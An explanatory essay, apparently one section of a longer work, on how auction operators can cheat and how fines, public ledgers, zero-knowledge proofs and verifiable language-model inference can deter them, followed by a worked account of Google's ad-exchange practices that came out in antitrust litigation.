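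The operator can still invent bidders, but it has to seal their bids without seeing the real ones. If it also had to open every fake bid, a fake bid of 9 would have the same effect as a reserve price of 9. The auction already uses the most profitable reserve price, so the operator would gain nothing.

But nobody can open a sealed bid without the bidder's help. Bidders sometimes lose their connections, and if the auction waited for every bid to be opened, anyone could halt it by submitting a sealed bid and disappearing. Restarting would be worse, because the operator would already have read some of the bids. The plain auction therefore counts an unopened bid as zero.

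Suppose Ana is the only real bidder, the item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to her, and the reserve is 1. An honest operator earns 1. A dishonest operator seals a fake bid of 2 and waits for Ana to open hers. If she bid 2, the operator opens the fake bid, and she wins the tie and pays 2. If she bid 1, the operator leaves the fake bid sealed, and she pays 1 and sees only that another bidder failed to respond. The dishonest operator earns 1.5 on average.

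Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy, the deferred revelation auction, fines anyone who leaves a bid sealed and gives the money to the winner. Suppose the fine is 1. If Ana bid 2, the operator still earns 2 by opening the fake bid. If she bid 1, the operator earns nothing either way, because opening the fake bid makes her lose, and leaving it sealed brings in 1 from her but costs 1 in fines. The operator's average earnings are back to 1, the same as for honest play.

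### How large the fine has to be

If everyone knows the item is worth at most 10 to any bidder, a fine slightly above 10 is enough. An operator that left a bid sealed to make a sale would then pay out more than it received. A smaller fine may also work, depending on how quickly very high values become unlikely.

The hazard rate at v is f(v) / (1 − F(v)), which measures how likely a value is to lie right at v, given that it is at least v. A distribution has a monotone hazard rate if this rate never falls as v rises. Evenly spread and exponential distributions qualify, but distributions in which extreme values are more common than in the exponential do not. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that when every bidder's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough. For values spread evenly between 0 and 10, the fine is 5. The fine doesn't depend on the number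 of bidders, and it works even if only the operator knows that number.

The proof compares the operator's possible gain with the virtual value. Suppose the operator leaves a fake bid sealed so that it can sell to a bidder with value v. It collects at most v and pays a fine of r, leaving at most v − r. Under a monotone hazard rate, v − r never exceeds the virtual value. For example, in the even case, v − 5 is at most 2v − 10 for any bidder above the reserve. The honest auction earns the highest available virtual value on average, so hiding bids can't earn more.

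Ganesh and Zhang (2025) proved in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* that no smaller fine works for all such distributions. For example, if a single buyer's value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best reserve is 1. With a fine of 0.8, the operator can profit by sealing a fake bid of 1.2. About 30% of the time, the buyer's value is above 1.2, and the operator opens the bid and earns an extra 0.2. About 6.7% of the time, the value is between 1 and 1.2, and the operator leaves the bid sealed and pays the fine. The average gain is 0.060 and the average cost is 0.053. With a fine of 1, the average cost would be 0.067, more than the gain.

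Ferreira and Weinberg's guarantee is weaker when high values are more common. They consider distributions in which the virtual value rises by at least α whenever the value rises by 1, for some α between 0 and 1. One example, with α = 1/2, is a distribution in which the chance of exceeding v falls as 1/v². With several bidders, they could prove only approximate credibility, meaning that honest play earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of what the best undetectable cheating would. For some distributions in this class, no fine does better. With n bidders, a sufficient fine is

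(2n² / (εα))^((1−α)/α) × (1 − α)^(−1/α) × the reserve.

With ten bidders, α = 1/2 and ε = 1%, this comes to 160,000 times the reserve.

No fine deters the operator from faking bids when bidders' values follow the equal-revenue distribution, in which a value exceeds v with probability 1/v for any v above 1. A seller who posts a price p sells with probability 1/p and so earns 1 on average at every price. Suppose the fine is 100. The operator seals ten fake bids, starting at 10,000, with each one 100 times the one before. If Ana bids below 10,000, the operator opens all the fake bids and sells nothing. If she bids more, it opens the fake bids below hers and leaves the rest sealed.

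Ana's value exceeds 10,000 only once in 10,000 auctions, and ten fines cost at most 1,000, so the fines average no more than 0.1. Each fake bid works like a separate posted price and brings in about 0.99. The operator therefore earns roughly 9.8 after fines, instead of 1. If the fine goes up, the operator starts its fake bids higher.

The largest fake bid in this example is a 1 followed by 22 zeros, which no real buyer could pay. When values have a known ceiling, a fine above that ceiling still works. But a fine based on typical bids may be far too small for a market in which a few buyers would pay enormous sums.

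### One record for everyone

In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction the envelopes pass through the operator, which can show different bidders different records. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) gives an example in which the operator announces the end of sealing to different bidders at different times. The operator could tell one bidder, Ana, at 10:00 p.m. that sealing is over, and ask her at 10:10 to open her bid. At 10:20, knowing Ana's bid, it seals a fake bid and sends the envelope only to another bidder, Ben. It then tells Ben at 11:00 that sealing is over. To both bidders, the auction appears to have followed the announced order.

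The operator uses this trick when Ana's bid is high. It can then demand more from Ben at little risk, because Ana will buy if he doesn't. With a monotone hazard rate, the ordinary fine already makes the trick unprofitable. With heavier tails, the trick is why Ferreira and Weinberg's guarantee is only approximate.

Chitra and colleagues have the bidders post their envelopes on a public broadcast channel, where every message reaches everyone at once. The operator can add messages but can't delete, delay or change anyone else's. A traditional saleroom has this property. Online, they propose a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Each bidder pays a deposit along with the sealed bid and loses it if the bid stays sealed. The auction is then exactly credible for every α above 0, with a deposit of

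(n/α)^((1−α)/α) × (1/(1−α))^(1/α) × the reserve

when α is below 1.

| Chance that a value exceeds v | Sufficient fine with private messages | Sufficient fine with a public record |
|---|---|---|
| Falls exponentially or faster, with a monotone hazard rate | the reserve | the reserve |
| Falls as 1/v², ten bidders | 160,000 times the reserve, credible to within 1% | 80 times the reserve |
| Falls as 1/v | none | none |

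A public record doesn't help in the last case because the cheating works on a single buyer, so the operator has nobody else to show a different record to. In the middle case, each of the ten bidders would have to deposit $8,000 for a sale with a $100 reserve. Chitra and colleagues acknowledge that such large deposits are a limitation.

An ascending version by Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg works for all distributions. Ganesh and Zhang describe it as an ascending auction on fast-forward. Bidders first seal their bids, then the price rises in large steps, perhaps doubling each round. Anyone who stays in adds to their deposit, so abandoning a fake bid becomes more and more expensive for the operator. If the last bidders all quit between one price and the next, they reveal their sealed bids and the operator works out where an ordinary ascending auction would have stopped. The auction usually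 takes few rounds, but there is no guaranteed maximum.

### Selling several items

Ganesh and Zhang extend the public version to sales that meet the matroid condition, such as a sale of k identical licences to bidders who each want one. In these sales, the operator can also cheat by misstating the supply. For example, it might announce k + 1 licences and make sure that one of its own fake bidders wins the extra one. Ganesh and Zhang proved that the deposits that work for one item also deter this.

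With private messages, one fine may have to cover several sales. Suppose there are two licences, two real buyers and a reserve of 1. The operator tells each buyer about the same two fake bids, one of 10 and one just above 1, but not about the other buyer. It can sell to both buyers by leaving only the lower fake bid sealed. With k licences, a deposit of k times the reserve makes up for this if buyers' values have a monotone hazard rate.

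Outside the matroid condition, no deposit is large enough in every case. Suppose values follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, and both the reserve and the deposit are 1. The operator invents Xavier, who can share the supply with any other winners, and Yvonne, who needs all of it. Both bid 3. If the operator opens both bids, Xavier and the real winners together outbid Yvonne, and the real winners pay what they would have paid anyway. But if Ana bids more than 3 and every other real bidder bids below the reserve, the operator leaves Xavier's bid sealed. Ana then competes with Yvonne alone and pays 3. After losing the deposit of 1, the operator keeps 2, twice what it would have earned honestly. If the deposit is larger, the operator only has to make the fake bids higher. Sales in which some buyers want a whole package and others want parts of it can allow this kind of cheating.

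### Proofs about a secret rule

Sellers sometimes have good reason to keep part of the rule secret. Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer. If the publisher offered at least that much, the publisher would pay only the secret price. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells the story and shows how to do without the lawyer.

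A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a seller's secret price is 12, or 1100 in binary. She seals each digit separately, as a random power of g for a 0 and a random power of h for a 1. Ana then says that she would pay up to 10. The seller proves that the sealed number is above 10, and Ana learns only that. If Ana had said 15, she would have bought the item for 12, with proof that the price had been 12 all along. The calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

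Canetti and colleagues proved that any mechanism can run with its rule sealed, given standard cryptographic assumptions. At the start, the operator seals the whole rule and proves that it has certain properties, such as being strategy-proof and ensuring that nobody loses by taking part and bidding honestly. At the end, the operator proves that the outcome follows from the sealed rule and the participants' reports. This would stop the operator of a second-price auction from raising the reserve after reading the bids, even if the reserve remained secret.

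But a biased rule can pass these tests. Suppose the sealed rule adds 4 to any bid from Ben's company before comparing bids. Ana bids 10 and the company bids 7, which counts as 11. The company wins and pays 6, the lowest bid that would have matched Ana's after the bonus. The rule is strategy-proof, nobody loses by taking part, and the operator followed it exactly. The method would also let Ana demand proof that the rule treats all bidders alike, but she has to think of asking. Canetti and colleagues remark that in many applications it is unclear exactly what statement to prove.

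Secrecy may also work against participants. Canetti and colleagues suggest, for example, using it to hire several workers without letting them compare the detailed terms of their contracts.

### Sharing the calculation, or trusting a chip

Another approach prevents any single operator from seeing the bids. In secure multi-party computation, several computers calculate the result together from fragments of each bid. Ana could split her bid of 10 into 17, −4 and −3 and send one number to each of three computers. If she draws the fragments at random from a large enough range, no two of them reveal her bid. The computers can add the fragments directly, but they need longer procedures to compare bids. Canetti and colleagues cite an auction of sugar-beet growing allowances in Denmark as a real use of cryptography to keep bids private.

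Many of these methods assume that most participants are honest. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that an online operator can create thousands of fake bidders, who would then be the majority. A fixed group of known institutions can run the computers instead, but then bidders have to trust them not to collude. The methods are also often complicated and need more than two rounds. Timed encryption, which lets anyone decrypt a bid after a delay, would deal with bids that bidders never reveal. Chitra and colleagues object that it slows the auction down and requires stronger assumptions.

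Trusted hardware needs less calculation. A processor runs the auction program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program, so bidders can check whether it matches the published version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving what AI models produced, notes that such statements are only as reliable as the hardware. Bidders have to trust the manufacturer and hope that the operator can't tamper with the machine, which may be in the operator's own building. The operator still controls which messages reach the program.

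### Proving which model produced an answer

An auction program compares only a few numbers, whereas a language model that ranks offers or proposes terms performs billions of operations for each answer. Participants would want proof that the announced model, with the announced instructions, produced the result, because they can't reliably judge this from the answer itself. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives as examples a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user.

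In Solberg's system, Sable, the provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It then has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimals and their results can change slightly with the order of the operations. A slight change can lead to a different word, which can change everything after it. A graphics processor then produces a proof that every step from the prompt to the answer was correct. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

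Language models often pick each word by a weighted random draw, so an operator could also rerun the model until it recommended Ben. Sable ties the draws to a number that the client supplies. This stops the operator from choosing among different draws.

These proofs were far from practical in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token, or word fragment, from a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate overstates the time needed because it assumes a separate proof for every token, when one proof can cover a whole answer. Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with much smaller models in *zkGPT*, and Solberg puts their proving time for GPT-2 at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

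By November 2026, Sable could prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

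Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, in the same month. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives the system's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that it handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one processor, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. It also keeps the weights secret, whereas Sable's proofs would reveal a private model's weights after about 20,000 uses. But FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof and doesn't check random draws. If the operator cuts an answer short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter answer.

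Each proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, which isn't quite the original, so an operator that wants to prove its answers has to serve that version to customers. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version disagreed with the original about the most likely next token in 13.7% of positions. The difference in usefulness may be much smaller, because the whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

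The prompt also matters, because an operator could run the announced model with a hidden instruction to favour Ben. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to let providers prove that they used a committed prompt without disclosing it or changing how they normally run the model. One of Song's proofs, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the startup Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding for such proofs, and that its proofs are limited to 16,000 tokens for now.

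Spending a few cents and a minute or two on a proof would hardly matter in a negotiation over a house, but an advertising auction has to finish in milliseconds. The operator could instead prove only some of its decisions, after making them. It would publish a sealed record of all its decisions, and someone else would then pick 1% of them at random for the operator to prove. At Sable's overhead, this would add about half to the cost of running the model, instead of multiplying it by more than 40. An operator that cheated in one decision out of a thousand would often escape detection, but regular cheating would soon show up.

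Another option is to check less of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider seals a record of the calculation and reveals only a path through the network. Sealing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. This check can miss changes outside that path, so it is better at catching large or repeated substitutions than at catching a single altered step.

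### Who gets into the record, and for whom they bid

All these proofs cover only the bids in the record. If the operator tells Ana that her envelope arrived too late, it can still prove that it ran the auction correctly among the others. On a public ledger, Ana posts the envelope herself and can see whether it is there. With private messages, she needs a signed receipt from the operator and a published list to compare it with. Neither the ledger nor the receipt helps if the operator refused to let her register.

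Measures that keep fake bidders out can also exclude genuine ones. Lovén and colleagues tested programs that check a public auction record for signs of cheating. The programs rejected every kind of altered record that the researchers' proof had identified, but they accepted an invented bidder once the researchers removed the check against a list of registered participants. Such a list is therefore useful, but whoever keeps it can leave out genuine bidders. Deposits deter fake bids without a list, but they also exclude bidders who don't have the cash.

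If a model has learned in training to prefer Ben's company, each of its rankings can still come with a valid proof. Publishing the weights may not reveal the preference either, because people can't easily read it off billions of numbers. To find it, participants have to compare how the model treats similar offers, and some of these tests don't need the operator's cooperation.

An affiliate such as Ben's company can register, pay its deposit and seal a genuine bid. Sealing stops the company from reading Ana's bid of 10 and then bidding 10.50. But in a first-price auction that pays the fines to the winner, the company could get around this by sealing bids of 8, 10.50, 12 and 14 under different names. After Ana opens her bid, the company opens the first two and wins at 10.50. It is fined for not opening the other two, but as the winner it receives those fines. Ganesh and Zhang's version, which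 destroys forfeited deposits, would make this expensive.

The company could also submit a single sealed bid of 11, which is what winning is worth to the group, and beat Ana within the rules. If the operator had promised not to sell to its own affiliates, Ana would need ownership records to detect a breach, because the company's bid looks the same as a stranger's.

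## What ad exchanges did with the bids they could see

Since Google opened its online display advertising exchange, AdX, in September 2009, it has run auctions in which its own buying tools bid. It also owned the software through which most publishers sold their ad space. Litigation has since revealed in unusual detail how Google used that position.

### The chain from advertiser to page

Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan (2012), in *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction*, describe the AdX auction they helped design at Google. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server, the program that decides which ad fills each slot, sends an exchange a description of the page and the reader, along with the lowest price the publisher will accept. The exchange passes a description on to buying tools, which bid on behalf of advertisers. It then picks a winner and a price, and the ad appears. All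 of this has to happen within a few hundred milliseconds. The exchange may describe the reader differently from the publisher, so its operator also controls what bidders know about what they are buying.

Google had a product at every step. Small advertisers bid through Google Ads (formerly AdWords) and large ones through Display & Video 360. AdX ran the auction, and DoubleClick for Publishers was the ad server. Mansour and colleagues point out that a higher price can mean more commission for both the exchange and the buying tool, even though the buying tool is supposed to be the advertiser's agent.

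In April 2025, in the US government's case in Virginia, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for exchanges and for publisher ad servers, where its share was about 90%. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, because publishers had to use the ad server to get live bids from AdX. The government failed to prove its claim about advertisers' tools. AdExchanger (2025) reported that Google stressed that part of the ruling in its response and said publishers choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective.

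A second case, which Texas and other states filed in December 2020, deals more with the auctions themselves. In June 2025 Judge Sean Jordan let a dozen states take antitrust claims to a jury and 15 take claims of deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). The deception claims matter most for judging whether an operator followed its own rules, because a firm can break antitrust law while doing exactly what it announced. Jordan then postponed the trial until the Virginia case reached final judgment (Berg 2025, *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*). Brinkema did not rule on remedies in that case until September 2026, when the court refused to order a sale of AdX. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo 2026) gives a 30-day deadline for the final judgment. The states'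 claims about Google's secret programs were therefore still allegations at that point.

### First Look and Last Look

Ad servers used to offer a slot to one exchange after another, in order of the average price each had paid. Google's ad server made an exception for AdX, which could compete with a live price before any other exchange had a turn. People in the trade called this First Look.

Suppose a rival exchange has paid the publisher 5 on average, but today one of its buyers, Ben, would pay 9. Google's ad server first checks whether anyone on AdX will beat 5. Ana gets the slot there for 6, and the ad server never contacts Ben's exchange, so that exchange can't tell what happened. AdX gains a sale, Ben loses the slot, his exchange loses a sale, and the publisher may miss out on as much as 3.

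Google argued in its defence that publishers earned more than under the old fixed order, because AdX won only when it beat what the rival usually paid. That was an improvement on a bad system, but a live price from every exchange would have been better. First Look broke no rule, because Google openly marketed the underlying feature as dynamic allocation.

Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code on the page collects live offers from several exchanges before the ad server chooses. The best offer went into Google's ad server, which passed it to AdX as the price to beat, an arrangement called Last Look. Suppose Ben's exchange offers 7, while on AdX Ana bids 10 and the next bid is 5. If AdX couldn't see the 7, it would offer its second price, 5, and lose. Because it can see the 7, it sells to Ana for 7.01.

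The publisher earns a cent more on this sale. Ben might have bid 9, but he gets no chance to reply. His exchange will increasingly win only the slots that buyers on AdX have already declined at that price, which gives its customers a reason to bid less or leave. If they do, the publisher loses the competition that produced the 7.

Google answered that Last Look was a by-product of header bidding, because publishers themselves entered the rival's price as a floor and any auction with a floor lets bidders beat it. This is a fair description of the mechanics, but Google wrote the ad server and gave no other exchange the same opportunity. Brinkema treated First Look and Last Look as advantages that Google could give AdX because publishers were tied to its ad server. Publishers who understood and disliked the rules still couldn't easily leave, so disclosing the rules did little to restrain Google.

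### A fee that changed from sale to sale

AdX normally kept 20% of what the advertiser paid. Under dynamic revenue sharing, Google varied the percentage from sale to sale but still aimed for an average of 20%.

Suppose the price on AdX is 10 and a rival exchange offers the publisher 8.50. After a 20% fee, AdX could pay the publisher only 8 and would lose the sale, so it cuts its fee to 15% and wins by matching the 8.50. On the next page view, the price on AdX is again 10, but the best outside offer is only 5. AdX takes a 25% fee, and the publisher gets 7.50.

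| | Publisher receives | AdX keeps | Rival exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% fee | 8.50 + 8.00 = 16.50 | 2.00 | sells one slot |
| Variable fee averaging 20% | 8.50 + 7.50 = 16.00 | 4.00 | sells nothing |

If the 8.50 is instead the publisher's own floor and no rival has made an offer, a fixed fee leaves the first slot unsold and the publisher gets 8 in all, compared with 16 under the variable fee. This is Google's efficiency argument. It is a good argument for sales that would otherwise fail, but it does not apply to sales that the lower fee takes from another exchange.

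Publishers could see what they received but not what Ana had paid, so they couldn't calculate the fee on a single sale. The 25% fee was a breach if the contract promised 20% on every sale, though one with an innocent explanation, that Ana had paid less, and it was no breach if the contract promised only an average of 20%. The French competition authority found in June 2021 that Google's ad server had passed rivals' prices to AdX, which used them to vary its commission. Google did not contest the facts and accepted a fine of €220 million.

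### Project Bernanke and the optional second bid

Mansour and colleagues openly explained a peculiarity of the AdX auction. Exchanges receive bids from buying tools and ad networks, which may each represent many advertisers. Suppose Ana bids 10 and Ben bids 8 through the same network, and the best bid from any other network is 5. If each network sends only its highest bid, the exchange receives 10 and 5, and Ana's bid wins at a price of 5. The network can still charge her 8, the second-highest bid it received, and keep 3.

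The designers considered several ways to stop this. They could have required networks to disclose all their bids, but networks might have lied, and contracts forcing them to comply would have slowed the adoption of AdX. Google could have told advertisers the price of each slot directly, but that would have alienated the networks. So the designers let each network submit an optional second bid. The winning network pays the highest of three numbers: the best bid from another network, its own second bid, and the publisher's floor. Google Ads' contracts with its advertisers required second-price auctions, and it used the second bid to meet that requirement. In the example, it would send both 10 and 8, and the publisher would get 8.

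Mansour and colleagues also calculated what publishers would lose if a winning network withheld its second bid. With k networks of equal size, the loss is at most 1/k of the proper price, and usually far less. Suppose ten advertisers' bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and there is no price floor. If each advertiser has a 10% chance of using the winning network, the formula gives an average loss of about 1%; if the chance is 50%, the same reasoning gives about 11%. The designers left open what would happen if advertisers gathered at the largest networks, and Google's own network was very large.

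Google began Project Bernanke in 2013. According to the states, Google Ads stopped passing on some second-highest bids and used the money it saved to raise other bids. Engadget says the pooled money went only into bids made through Google Ads. In the sale above, Google Ads would withhold Ben's 8, so the publisher would get 5 while Ana still paid 8, leaving 3 in the pool. Suppose that on the next page view Ana bids 10 and an advertiser using another tool bids 12. Google Ads raises Ana's bid to 13, and she wins at 12. It charges her 10 and takes the other 2 from the pool. In the states' own illustration, which MediaPost retells, a $10 bid through Google Ads also beats a $12 bid for space on *USA Today*'s website.

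The publisher receives 17 over the two sales, when honest second-price auctions would have paid 18 (8, then 10). Ana gets two slots and is no worse off. The other advertiser loses a slot that it valued more than she did. Google has 1 left in the pool and collects fees on both sales. If the slots belong to different publishers, one loses 3 and the other gains 2. AdExchanger reports that a version called Global Bernanke ran only when advertisers bought through AdX, so it also drew business to Google's exchange.

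Those who lost out could not detect this. A publisher that received 5 would assume that nobody else had bid more, and the advertiser who bid 12 would assume that someone valued the slot more highly. Whether it was a safe deviation depends on what Google had promised, and to whom. The exchange's rules allowed any network to leave out its second bid, and Google didn't break its contracts with advertisers, since Ana paid no more than a second-price auction within Google Ads would have charged. But the states accuse Google of misrepresenting to publishers what kind of auction it ran, and Techdirt's *States' 3rd Amended Antitrust Complaint Against Google Looks A Lot More Damning* (2022) says the conduct, if the states' account is right, is close to fraud.

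Google acknowledged in court that it didn't tell publishers how Bernanke worked, according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*. But it denied having an unfair advantage and compared the data involved to what other buying tools keep. That comparison holds only if Google used its own clients' bids, and accounts differ on whether it did. The Verge describes past bids made through Google Ads, the kind of data any buying tool would have for its own clients. Competition Policy International's *Google’s “Project Bernanke,” Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads* describes bids from outside advertisers on the exchange, which only the operator could see.

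In September 2022 Judge Kevin Castel, who was then hearing the states' case against Google, let its central claims proceed. According to The Verge, he thought Google might have competed unfairly through programs like Bernanke, but he dismissed a claim that Google had colluded with Facebook.

### Floors built from a bidder's own past

The original AdX did not add its own reserve price to the publisher's. Mansour and colleagues thought that an extra reserve price would leave more slots unsold and drive publishers elsewhere. The states allege that Google reversed this policy in 2015 with a program called Reserve Price Optimization, which set reserve prices for individual bidders based on their past bids.

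Suppose Ana bids in repeated auctions for an ad slot that is worth 10 to her, and the best rival bid is always 5. The program sets her floor, the lowest price at which she can win, at 80% of her usual bid. If she usually bids 10, her floor rises to 8 and she pays 8 instead of 5. The publisher gets most of the extra 3, and the exchange takes a share. Ana can't tell from the price that the program raised it, because a rival's bid or the publisher's own floor could have produced the same price. Zeng compares the alleged manipulation of Google's auctions to shill bidding.

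Each auction, taken alone, still follows second-price rules, because the floor is set before Ana bids. But bidding her true value is no longer her best strategy. If she bids 6, her floor falls to 4.80 and she pays 5, which saves her 3,000 over a thousand page views. The states say that Google kept encouraging advertisers to bid their true values. Google publicly described the feature in 2016 as a way to earn publishers more. It probably did, and any seller would like a floor close to what the buyer will pay. The objection is that Google kept quiet about the feature while bidders relied on advice that no longer held.

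### Raising the price of search ads a little at a time

Google sets every part of the auction rule for the ads beside its search results, which involve no outside exchange or publisher. Judge Amit Mehta examined the pricing of these ads in a separate government case and ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads.

Advertisers in these auctions pay per click, so Google considers both the bid and how likely the ad is to be clicked. In a simplified version, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its probability of a click. Suppose Ana bids 10 and her ad has a 10% chance of a click, while Ben bids 8 and his has a 5% chance. Their scores are 1 and 0.4, so Ana gets the top place. She pays 4 per click, the lowest bid that would have kept her there.

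One of the adjustments Mehta described, squashing, narrows the gap between ads that users are likely to click and ads that they aren't. If the rule raises each probability to a power s before multiplying, Ana pays

8 × (0.05 / 0.10)^s.

Ana's price is 4 when s = 1 and about 5.66 when s = 1/2. Both bids are the same and Ana still wins, but she pays 41% more. Google's real changes were smaller. Jerry Dischler, who ran its advertising business, testified that they could raise prices by 5% for a typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches.

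Google also used format pricing, which moved the winner's price closer to its bid when the ad had extra features such as additional links. Another rule sometimes swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, so an advertiser who wanted to be sure of first place had to bid well above the runner-up.

Mehta found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations, and that it did so without considering rivals' prices. Google argued that the adjustments brought prices closer to what the ads were worth, and that the ads had improved. Mehta accepted that Google had made improvements but concluded that Google could raise prices without any meaningful constraint from competitors.

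Mehta did not find that Google had cheated in its auctions. Google told advertisers that rank depended on bids, quality and context, but did not give the weights, so changing s from 1 to 1/2 did not violate the published rule. A cryptographic proof that Google had followed that rule would have been valid both before and after the change. To prevent such a change, the rule would have had to specify s. In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

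### Why exchanges moved to first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the exchange needs only the highest bid from each network, so Mansour and colleagues knew this format would have avoided the trouble with second bids. They rejected it as unstable because bidders who pay their own bids keep changing them in response to each other. AdX therefore ran second-price auctions for ten years.

With header bidding, a publisher compares results from several exchanges, so an exchange running a second-price auction could lose a sale even when it had the highest bid. Suppose one exchange has bids of 10 and 4 and another has bids of 6 and 5.50. Each sends the publisher its second-highest bid, and the publisher picks the second exchange because 5.50 is more than 4. The advertiser who bid 10 loses to one who bid 6. An exchange could avoid such losses by switching to a first-price auction, in which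 it sent the publisher its highest bid and charged the winner that amount. Many did so from about 2017. Some exchanges had already begun to charge more than the second price without saying so, and buyers who could no longer tell which rule applied came to prefer first-price auctions because they could check the price against their own bids. Google switched its exchange, AdX, to first-price auctions in 2019.

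After the switch to first-price auctions, the winner paid its own bid, so the exchange could no longer overcharge it by secretly setting a price between the second-highest bid and the highest. The switch also removed the gain from withholding a second bid on the exchange. Google gave up Last Look at the same time, so AdX and the header bidders made their offers without seeing each other's.

Advertisers still reached the exchange through buying tools. Google Ads could bid 6 on AdX for Ana and charge her 8 under its own internal auction, and the states allege that Google adapted Bernanke to first-price rules under the name Alchemist. Exchanges could still vary their fees and set price floors based on past bids. An advertiser also can't tell from a first-price bill which page view its bid was for. In 2018 it emerged that Index Exchange, a rival of AdX, had been keeping losing bids and reusing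 them when the same reader opened another page. An advertiser that bid 10 for the first page might pay 10 for a later one that it valued at 3, and the bill would still match a bid it had made. Index Exchange stopped after buyers objected.

Bidders in first-price auctions also need to know how much less they could have bid and still won. Google sends buyers on AdX the lowest bid that would have won each auction, which is useful if the number is accurate. However, a losing bidder can't check it alone, and the operator in Foscari, Tullii and Perchet's model lies about this kind of number.

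Google introduced unified pricing rules along with the switch. Publishers had often set a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges, to offset Google's advantages or to keep Google's rivals in business. Under the new rules, they had to set the same floor for everyone in Google's ad server. Suppose Ana, who buys through AdX, would pay up to 10 and bids on half of all page views. She bids 6 if her floor is 6, but only 5 if it is 4, while a rival exchange always offers 4.80. A publisher with a floor of 6 for AdX and 4 for others earns an average of 5.40 per page view. With a single floor of 4, it earns 4.90. With a single floor of 6, it earns 3, because the rival's offer is below the floor.

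Google announced these rules publicly, and publishers protested. Google argued that the same buyer could reach a slot through several exchanges and look for the lowest floor, and that equal floors would let the highest bid win. Most publishers had set unequal floors on purpose, so this argument would matter only to those who had done so by mistake. Brinkema found the rules anticompetitive. She also rejected Google's broader argument, that the law doesn't require a firm to share its technology with competitors, because the rules restricted Google's own customers.

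### How the practices came to light

Google announced First Look and the unified pricing rules itself, and publishers could work out Last Look from how their own ad servers handled header bids. The French investigation into AdX's fees began with complaints from publishers, including News Corp.

Bernanke stayed hidden from 2013 until April 2021, when Google filed a court document without blacking out the relevant passages and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it. The document contained little beyond the project's name, the fact that publishers hadn't been told and a figure of $230 million, the project's 2013 revenue as forecast in an internal presentation that year. How Bernanke worked became public only in January 2022, when the states' amended complaint was unsealed. Such delays can leave injured parties too late to sue. PubMatic, a rival exchange, argues in its *Amended Complaint* (2026)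 that it still can, partly because Google fraudulently concealed Bernanke, its variable fees and a third program, Poirot.

Under Poirot, Google's tool for large advertisers used bidding data to compare the prices it paid on other exchanges with what honest second-price auctions should have charged, and lowered its bids where the prices looked too high. Google presented this as protection for advertisers, while the US government argued that it diverted their spending to AdX. Few advertisers placed enough bids on enough exchanges to run such a comparison themselves.

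The search-ad adjustments became public through internal documents and sworn testimony at the 2023 trial. Advertisers could see the price of every click in their accounts, but they could not easily tell whether a 5% rise came from an adjustment or from a week of stronger competition.

In 2016 the *Guardian* bought advertising space on its own website and compared what it paid as an advertiser with what it received as a publisher. In the worst cases, it received 30 pence of each pound it spent. The next year it sued the exchange Rubicon Project over fees that it said Rubicon had not disclosed, and the two later settled. The same test could have exposed the gap between the 8 Ana paid and the 5 the publisher received under Bernanke, but only if it compared payments sale by sale. An average over many purchases would have hidden much of the gap, because Google Ads overpaid for some slots.

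## Testing an auction from the bidder's side

The *Guardian* could check how much money exchanges took because it was both the buyer and the seller. A bidder that only buys can still experiment with its own bids. It needs only many similar auctions and a record of what it bid, whether it won and what it paid, not the operator's code.

### Comparing payments with win rates

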